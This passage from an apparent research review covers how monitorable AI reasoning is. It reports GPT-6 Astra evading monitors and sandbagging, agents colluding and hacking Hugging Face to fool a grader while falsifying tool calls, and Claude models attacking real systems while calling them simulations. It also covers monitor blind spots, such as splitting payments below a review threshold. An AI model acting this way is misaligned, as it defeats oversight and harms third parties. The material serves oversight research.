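Astra's higher scores for actions only partly reflect a real improvement over Sol. Its final answers more often cited the patient's opinion or a hint that the researchers had encoded. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, acknowledged hints in its reasoning but never in its answers. On the covert side tasks, however, Astra scored better because it hid its violations less skilfully than Sol did. In two other tests, most of the difference came from the monitor's errors on Sol's runs, and in one of these the errors were only two missed cases.

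In its tests for the same system card, UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in the later turns of a long task. Outside users receive summaries rather than the raw reasoning, and in UK AISI's long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

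Weaker monitoring also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests show Astra behaving better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the flags leave out any misbehaviour the monitor missed. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's (invented figures), half as many flags would mean only a third less misbehaviour, ignoring false alarms. Astra probably behaved better in these tasks, but the flags alone don't show by how much.

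Astra's awareness of testing creates a similar difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

### Control over the form of reasoning

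The tests so far measure what a model's reasoning happens to reveal. Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or ending each sentence with a given word. Following these instructions is harmless, but a model that can avoid a word on request while solving a problem might also be able to leave out words that would alert a monitor. When controllability is high, reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is therefore weaker evidence that the model behaved well, although high controllability doesn't show that the model is inclined to hide anything.

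In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models could rarely control their reasoning when instructed to, which it found reassuring. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary problem with one instruction about the reasoning. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger open models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning. It also fell with reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small open model. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

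Six months later, however, OpenAI found that on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. It compared reasoning of similar length because short reasoning is easier to control. Astra also tends to write less, so the difference may be larger in ordinary use. In UK AISI's own test, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though control still weakened over long stretches.

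One physics question included an instruction to alternate capital and small letters throughout the reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to follow the instruction, but did not follow it. Sol wrote mostly symbols and also failed to follow it. Astra complied from the first word, without mentioning the instruction, and worked through the calculation. All three models got the answer right, so complying did not keep Astra from solving this problem.

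The March results were accurate for the models of the time, and OpenAI said then that it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low. OpenAI proposed the test as an early warning of changes like the one seen in Astra, but that change came before developers had a proven replacement for reading the reasoning.

There is also some evidence that Astra is inclined to evade monitors. In one test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but did not ask it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote less and the monitor caught less, although a monitor with full access still caught every case. When OpenAI told Astra to conceal misconduct, it evaded reasoning-only monitors far more often than Sol did. Monitors with full access caught nearly all the sabotage but missed most deliberate underperformance.

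### Anthropic's and Google's models

Anthropic describes a similar problem in its Mythos models, which it makes available only to vetted users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". This conclusion is more cautious than OpenAI's conclusion about Astra, which rests on direct measurements of how much monitors detect.

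Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-running deception. These findings are more reassuring about obvious misconduct than about concealment, because a model that is good at concealment is most likely to produce a clean record.

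An earlier model in the class, Claude Mythos Preview, showed a different mismatch. The post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes tests in which the model took over a task where someone had already begun to compromise a piece of research. It continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it continued, its output disagreed with its reasoning much more often than theirs did. A monitor could use this disagreement as a warning only if it saw the reasoning as well as the output.

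Some of the comparison for Google's models comes from outside the company. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that even weaker Gemini models have more than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test did not exist yet. If these results are right, high control did not first appear with Astra, and neither a model's release date nor its general ability is a good guide to how much control it has.

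Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes tests of how capable the company's models are of stealth and how much they understand about their own situation. The results indicate what a model could do if nobody monitored it, and whether it could evade a monitor on tasks that require difficult reasoning. Google DeepMind has invested heavily in monitoring reasoning, but thinks developers should also prepare to lose that ability.

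### How training can spoil the text

Developers can make reasoning text less reliable for detecting misbehaviour by rewarding or penalising what it contains. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied coding models that cheated on tests. Their monitor could catch the cheating by reading the reasoning, but when training penalised thoughts about cheating, the models learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary from thezvi, argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because they would lose it in the cases where they most need it.

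Guan and colleagues later tried this on a broader mix of tasks, using models the size of o4-mini. One run rewarded reasoning that made the model's next actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, at first because the reasoning became much shorter. It kept falling after the length levelled off, and some of the reasoning consisted of a single irrelevant word, such as "Weasel". Another run penalised discussion of three topics, including cheating on tests. This lowered monitorability slightly on only one of the suite's 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, so a developer with fewer tests could easily have missed the effect.

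Google has since measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the result more convincing because it shows that cheating had not simply become too routine to mention.

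Rewarding a model's reasoning text doesn't always do damage. Google DeepMind has developed a framework for predicting when it will, based on whether one honest piece of reasoning could earn both the reward for the final output and the reward for the reasoning text.

- The rewards conflict if the computation that earns the best output can't be described in text that also scores well. A reward for passing tests by any means conflicts with a penalty for writing about cheating.
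- They are independent if an honest description can still score well. A model rewarded for writing in capitals can announce in capitals that it is about to cheat.
- They are aligned if better reasoning text also leads to better answers, as when a developer rewards correct intermediate steps.

Google DeepMind's researchers tested the framework on a coding task and a task that involved tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. A penalty for long reasoning counted as a conflict in the coin task because it led the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which helps explain why some earlier experiments had found no damage to monitorability. The framework assumes that the reasoning was honest before training began, so it can't identify problems that a model already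 had.

A developer can apply such pressure by accident. In reinforcement learning, other language models often grade the model's work. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that some of these graders could see the reasoning of recent models during training. OpenAI discovered this when it ran a new system for detecting such mistakes on past training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning was exposed in 8% of training episodes.

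OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected. Redwood Research mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

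Redwood Research's remaining concern is about rare statements. For example, a model might mention a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader might mark it down each time. With 1.5% of all runs affected, that would be 15 runs in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip). The overall monitorability score would hardly change, but over a very large amount of training the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's follow-up experiments mostly used more affected samples than any released model had, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded.

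### Explaining Astra's decline

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra became harder to monitor. It links the change to greater ability, because Astra has less need to write out its reasoning, and because models that are better at working without written reasoning also tend to have more control over it. This explains the short and empty reasoning well, but it explains less well why longer reasoning sometimes gives an independent-looking rationale for an answer that a patient's opinion influenced. The correlation could also arise because the same training improves both abilities. In the March experiments, size had only a modest effect on control, and that effect tapered off in larger models, which suggests that size alone does not give models control.

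OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the difference in control, although Astra's looped architecture attracted the most public attention. The company's finding that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning supports this, because an architecture normally stays the same during that training. The architecture might still make it easier for training to have this effect. Greater depth might also have contributed to Astra's ability to skip written steps, as Sheffield and colleagues suggested.

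Reinforcement learning probably had some effect, since control rose during training, whereas in earlier models it fell during training. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning. It graded reasoning by mistake in earlier models, which is a reason for some caution, but it now has a system for detecting this. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Guan and colleagues had warned that limits on length could lead a model to compress its reasoning, and that rewards for the final answer could also affect the reasoning before it. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on habits that make reasoning hard to monitor. Astra's compressed style is consistent with pressure on length, but a more capable model might also write that way without it.

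Pretraining data may have contributed too. The internet now contains many discussions of how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and a model trained on them might treat its reasoning as something an overseer will see. Astra's tendency to write less when told about a monitor fits this idea, but reinforcement learning could have produced the same tendency. The data alone also would not explain why control kept rising after pretraining ended. A developer could test the idea by training two small models that differ only in whether their data includes such discussions.

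Greater ability probably accounts for much of the shorter reasoning, while the growth in control more likely comes from something in the reinforcement learning. Public evidence can't fully separate the two causes, because reinforcement learning also makes models more capable. If indirect pressure is responsible, OpenAI could recover some of the loss by changing the rewards. If ability is responsible, each better model will probably be harder to monitor unless developers can counteract this.

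OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the increase in control and is studying monitors that read activations. It has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour holds in situations they weren't trained on. The system card does not give a figure for the limit.

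## What incidents, expert interviews and disclosure audits show

In developers' tests, researchers usually know what the model did before they use a monitor to assess it. Investigators lacked that knowledge in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. They had to work out what the agents had been trying to do from long records of the agents' reasoning, most of it readable.

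### Reading 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires each agent to attack a target program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account for METR.

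Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool the program that graded them. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grader worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

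This explanation is fairly convincing because it fits the agents' actions as well as their words. Many of them were already sure that their own task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. But Wijk and colleagues could not test the explanation by changing the reasoning and rerunning the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of them. A researcher also pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The investigation did not cover whether they did.

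The record of actions was less reliable than the record of reasoning. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but skilful falsification would be harder to spot. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their chains of thought. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest that OpenAI's efforts not to train on reasoning text may have left the agents unconcerned about a grader reading it. A company that uses an agent to handle its accounts should therefore get its list of payments from the bank rather than from a log on the agent's computer, which the agent might be able to alter.

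Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol also ran the other 5% of the agents. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

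Some of the reasoning was also hard to understand. When Wijk and colleagues paraphrased passages for publication, they bracketed the parts whose meaning they were unsure of. In an October report on a separate case of agent misconduct, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presume that OpenAI did so because readers would have struggled with the original. Such interpretations make the reasoning easier to read, but readers also have to trust that they are accurate.

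Davies and Bearman also cite OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face activity if it had been running. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. But the claim is untested, and a similar monitor at Anthropic did badly on an incident in which the model's reasoning was just as readable.

### Reasoning that explained the evidence away

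In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In their reasoning, the models kept calling the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake.

Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their stated beliefs. It now describes their reasoning as biased towards whatever would let them continue, and their behaviour as reckless.

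The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository and entered a real company's database. Its reasoning was easy to follow, but it mostly mistook the real systems for a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the results as real for only 1% of actions. For 72%, it had described them as part of a simulation, and for the rest it didn't address whether the system was real.

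The researchers then edited the evidence and resampled from just before the model committed to its plan. Clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations that mentioned it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. The model's remarks about a simulation were legible, but at that point they do not seem to have affected whether it took the harmful step.

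When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model apparently stopped only when the evidence left almost no doubt that the target was real, and carried on if there was even a slim possibility that it wasn't.

Reminding the model which systems the task covered also worked, but only briefly. If the reminder was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. After three more turns of its own work, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going contributed to the biased reasoning.

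Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, even though its reasoning correctly described the company as real. More evidence that the company was real made little difference to what it did, but a notice saying that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. The model's assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have influenced its behaviour. The two transcripts look similar to a reader because in each the model gives a reason why the attack is acceptable, and edits were needed to show which reason affected the behaviour.

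### What the models said when questioned

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at many points and questioned the models. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the malicious software, that figure was close to zero, even though the model had seen much more evidence.

The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, it withdrew the admission and replied that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

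In 225 of 300 responses, an internal research model said it would stop if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The model didn't strictly contradict itself, because it denied that the condition applied, but its promise would not have protected anyone who relied on it.

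Near the end of its run, the same model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. Its restraint in the original run was therefore probably luck, which a reviewer reading only that transcript could mistake for the model's usual behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute also found it hard to tell what Mythos 5 had believed when it took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. In August, with mixed findings from its analysis so far, the institute said it could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it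 was in a fictional test.

### Why legibility did not settle intent

Mythos 5's statements that its environment was simulated could have been an honest mistake, motivated reasoning that the model did not recognise, or a deliberate excuse. Measurements inside the network did not settle which. A natural language autoencoder produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the autoencoder can invent such descriptions, and it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

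Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than resampling or measurements of activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is hard to accept for these incidents, since the reasoning text supported the July conclusion that Anthropic later withdrew, and the follow-up answers changed with the wording and the supposed audience. Resampling also has weaknesses, because the edited transcripts were artificial and already contained the model's earlier misconduct. But it directly tested what would have made the model stop, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

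If the accounts agent pays a doubtful invoice after writing "this is probably a test", the company should ask whether the agent would have paid without that thought. If so, correcting the agent's belief about tests won't prevent the next bad payment.

### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. One was an offline monitor, which reviews activity afterwards. Another was the check in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This check approves or blocks each action before it happens. Neither monitor was in use during the original tests.

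| Model in the incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning | Check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have blocked 66% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing | Would have blocked 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of the attack | No figure given | Would have blocked 55% |

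The offline monitor classified the activity as harmless because of Mythos 5's reasoning. This effect is much larger than in the few cases where text misled OpenAI's monitors during training. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem alone, because the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only after the model had identified the harm in its reasoning.

An obvious response is to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would have caught both incidents, but it requires more computation and produces more false alarms. For the accounts agent, the first reviewer would see only the invoice, the records and the payment request. The second would also see the agent's explanation, but could not use it to cancel the first reviewer's alarm.

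Anthropic has also built live monitors that halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment. It found that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it designed them after the incidents, so this is a weak test of how they would handle new kinds of behaviour.

How much misconduct a monitor catches also depends on how much activity it reads. If it catches 90% of the misconduct in what it reads but reads only half of the activity, it catches about 45% overall, assuming misconduct is spread evenly. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra measure the catch rate but can't measure the share of activity that is monitored. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored none of the relevant runs. Anthropic says its offline monitoring now covers nearly all use of agents inside the company. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of their study, but they note that outside testers have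 found weaknesses in coverage.

### What a handful of incidents can support

These cases show that readable reasoning can mislead both investigators and monitors, but not how often it does. All of Anthropic's incidents occurred in hacking exercises from one partner, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. OpenAI's occurred on a benchmark full of impossible tasks. An agent that processes invoices rarely faces anything similar, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

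The known incidents were found because someone looked for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result makes undetected break-ins seem less likely, but the search would not have found a model that reasoned its way around a rule without going online.

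Milder forms of the behaviour appear elsewhere. In 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent Claude models, the model recognised a constraint in its reasoning and then justified ignoring it, most often on the grounds that nobody would check. The figures are approximate because they come from an automated classifier, and Anthropic is unsure how closely these episodes relate to what Mythos 5 did.

### Expert judgement about what will erode

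UK AISI interviewed experts to anticipate problems that have not yet caused an incident. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor and four co-authors drew on a literature review, their own analysis and 25 interviews with experts from frontier AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some affect written reasoning, while others affect safety tests, memory or measurements inside the network.

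Taylor and colleagues rated the pathways for severity and likelihood. Severity runs from low to extremely high and measures how badly a problem would damage the particular kind of oversight it affects. "Extremely high" means that the problem would substantially compromise that kind of oversight and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development, on a standard scale where "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. A rating of "likely" and "high" is therefore a forecast about one source of evidence, not the probability of a disaster.

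Their overall conclusion is that today's oversight will probably erode unless developers intervene, even though each pathway is uncertain. How strong this argument is depends on how far the pathways are independent. Suppose there were five, each with a 30% chance. If they were independent, the chance that at least one occurred would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If all five had the same cause, it could be as low as 30%. Many of the real pathways do share a cause, because more capable models are better at both recognising tests and working without written reasoning. Twenty pathways are therefore weaker evidence than twenty independent ones would be, although a shared cause would also make several kinds of oversight fail together.

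The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. UK AISI notes that this would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight. The experts also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, could prevent harm without written reasoning. Someone who expects latent reasoning to replace written reasoning and doubts those safeguards has much more reason to want limits on model architecture than someone who holds the opposite views.

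Astra's release four months later did not fully support either side of the first dispute. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do much more without one than earlier models could. Taylor and colleagues had recommended tracking what models can do in a single forward pass, which is where the change showed up, and this counts in favour of their judgement. Still, interviews record only what informed people expected at the time, and the 25 experts' views were not independent because they had read the same research.

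Taylor's personal summary is that oversight today is "Not great, not terrible", because AI systems that deliberately misbehave usually reveal it in their reasoning or admit it when asked. The Mythos 5 incident casts doubt on both ways of detecting misbehavior, though investigators could not establish whether that model misbehaved deliberately.

### Auditing what developers disclose

Davies and Bearman ask what developers would have to publish for outsiders to track this erosion. They argue that monitoring through reasoning text depends on five conditions, each of which matters only if the ones before it hold. They collected 21 candidate indicators and gave each up to five points for how informative it is, whether a proven method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers could collect it, and how willing they would be to publish it. They recommended one indicator for each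 condition, and the indicator for the first condition has two parts.

| Condition | Recommended indicator | Score out of 25 | Current disclosure by all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text exists, and complex reasoning needs it | Outside access to raw reasoning, plus basic facts about the architecture | 22 and 17 | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility rating from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial |
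| It is faithful | A set of tests that use hints, edits and paraphrases | 19 to 20 | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | 19 | Partial |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | How much a monitor improves with access to it | 16 | Full |

The audit covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. None fully reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman infer that full reporting is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their table supports a weaker claim, because it marks only the last indicator "full" for any developer. Anthropic's "full" mark looks generous. The recommended disclosure for that indicator compares monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both, and includes a scenario with biased reasoning, but for Anthropic, Davies and Bearman cite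 only a comparison with and without reasoning on one set of tests.

The scores are also rough. One person assigned them and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers, and only the top and bottom of each scale had definitions. Adding the five scores favours indicators that are easy to report. Training pressure on the reasoning text, for example, gets the maximum for informativeness but only 12 points overall, because outsiders can't verify it and developers don't want to reveal it. Readers could therefore learn from the full set of recommended indicators that a model had become harder to monitor, without learning that its training was responsible.

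A report of monitoring failures in real use scored 18, one point less than the recommended test of monitors. Aviation and the nuclear industry already publish such reports, but Davies and Bearman expect AI developers to resist doing so. Until developers publish them, outsiders will mostly learn about the incidents that companies choose to disclose.

An audit of published documents can't distinguish a company that doesn't run a test from one that runs it and keeps the result private, so Davies and Bearman want someone with access inside the companies to repeat their audit. They also concede that disclosure alone doesn't preserve anything. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in detail, received considerable criticism, and still released the model.

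### Who can see raw reasoning and architecture

Access to raw reasoning scored highest of the 21 indicators because outsiders need it to check most of the others. Davies and Bearman would give it to evaluators working inside developers, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. They accept two reasons for not making it public: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. A company that rents an accounts agent would not normally get access, so it would have to rely on a verifier's findings.

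Access currently depends on agreements with each developer. METR has seen raw reasoning from several companies' internal models. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts, most of them with small gaps. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages verbatim and could remove any non-public information. They stand by their conclusions, but say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can challenge its interpretation, and gave METR wide access for a separate investigation. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning when a specific safety question justifies it.

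The case for disclosing architecture is that readers can't tell from a model's chain of thought how much reasoning happened outside it. A looped model's chain of thought may look ordinary. Without design details, outsiders have to rely on statements like Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4.

However, a design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Davies and Bearman give its disclosure only two points out of five for feasibility. Anthropic says it would generally try to share such information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed, as a compromise, that developers report an externally verified figure for opaque serial depth. This would reveal much less about the design, though the verifier would still need to see it to check which steps count as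 readable.

Architecture also explains only part of the problem, since Mythos 5's failure did not require an unusual network. Disclosure to a few qualified verifiers seems worth the risk of leaks, but the verifiers would also need the raw reasoning and enough access to the model to rerun it with the evidence changed.

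## Approval systems and laws that demand reasons before an action

A company with little access to the model behind its accounts agent still controls whether a payment goes out. It can accept the agent's request as it stands, or hold the payment until the agent supplies a written justification that a reviewer can check without trusting anything unreadable. Holding every payment would be slow, and studies of human reviewers suggest it could also let more errors through.

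### When to demand a justification

The case for requiring a justification is stronger when an action could do more harm and is harder to undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that combines the two, which Anthropic used to grade its coding agent's actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Payments vary in the same way. A regular supplier can credit an overpayment against the next invoice, but a company may never recover money sent to a thief.

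A justification adds little when the action already looks wrong without one, as with a transfer of the company's whole balance to an unknown account.

It also matters whether an opaque segment of the reasoning could have influenced the action. If ordinary software copied the payee, amount and account number from records with trusted provenance labels, the segment could have affected only whether and when the company pays. If the agent typed those fields itself, the segment could have affected them too.

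Finally, the reviewer has to be able to check the reasons. "The order is open for €4,200" is easy to look up, but "The email reads like the supplier's usual style" is not, so a reviewer who accepts it is again trusting the agent's unwritten judgement.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the clearest case in which a monitor can learn little from actions alone. Suppose the company asks its agent to search 500 past payments for duplicates. Eight repeat an earlier payment, but the agent reports that it found none. It queried the database, opened the records and wrote a short reply, just as an honest agent would have if there were no duplicates. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, even monitors with full access missed most sandbagging.

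Here a justification would list the payments the agent compared, the rule it used to match them, and any near matches it rejected. The reviewer could then check a random sample of 50 of the 500 payments against the full set. The sample would have about a 57% chance of including at least one of the eight duplicates. Finding one would show that the agent did the job badly, but not that it did so deliberately.

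### A rule for deciding when to ask

The rule below is this reference's own illustration, not an established standard. It compares the cost of asking for a justification with the loss that asking would prevent. Let

- *p* be the chance that the action is wrong,
- *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead,
- *d*₁ the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches without a justification,
- *d*₂ the share the reviewer catches with one, and
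- *c* the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay.

Without a justification, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*₁). With one, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*₂), plus the cost *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × (*d*₂ − *d*₁) > *c*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a justification raises the share of errors caught by 30 percentage points, and each justification costs $0.50 to obtain and review. For a $40 refund, the expected saving is 0.001 × 0.3 × $40, or $0.012, so the company shouldn't require one. For a $250,000 payment, the expected saving is $75, so it should. The break-even point is a potential loss of about $1,667. A cost of $0.50 is realistic only if another model does the review. If a clerk does it at $5 per payment, the break-even point rises to about $16,700.

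*L* covers both severity and reversibility, and it should count only losses the company can't recover. When a problem is obvious from the action itself, *d*₁ is high and a justification adds little. Opaque influence can raise *p*, and reasons that a reviewer can check raise *d*₂.

The gain can also be negative. Reading Claude Mythos 5's reasoning cut the share of actions that Anthropic's offline monitor flagged from about 50% to about 1%. If reasons had the same effect on a payment reviewer, a drop of 49 percentage points, asking for them before the $250,000 payment would add an expected loss of about $122, even if asking were free.

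The rule needs a value for *p*, which a company may not have when errors are rare. If a wrong payment would lose $5,000, asking is worthwhile when more than about one payment in 3,000 is wrong. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, the company would need roughly 9,000 payments in a row without an error, and would have to be sure it hadn't missed any. It would have to start the count again for a new model. For very large payments, not knowing *p* precisely hardly matters, because almost any believable value justifies asking.

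An agent that chooses when to misbehave causes a worse problem. An average of one error in 1,000 predicts the risk of the next payment only if errors are roughly random. If the agent misbehaves only when nobody asks for reasons, it could have a good average and still be unreliable on every payment below the threshold. It could also split a $9,000 payment into six of $1,500. Asking for reasons would save an expected $0.45 on each, just under the cost of asking, so none would need a justification.

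The company can make this harder by applying the rule to each supplier's monthly total and by asking for reasons for a random sample of payments below the threshold. If it sampled 5% of them, it would have about a 26% chance of examining at least one of the six. The detection rates have the same weakness as *p*, because a reviewer who catches 80% of honest mistakes may catch far fewer errors that an agent has designed to pass review. For actions that could ruin the company, a fixed ban or a compulsory human check is safer than the formula.

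### What makes a justification more than a story

Language models easily write plausible reasons, so they can pass an approval step that only requires some text. Three tests make the requirement harder to meet.

1. Every claim must point to evidence that the reviewer can open, from a source whose origin is known.
2. A fresh reviewer, who has seen neither the agent's conversation nor its proposed action, must reach the same action from the text alone.
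3. The permission must cover only what the text supports.

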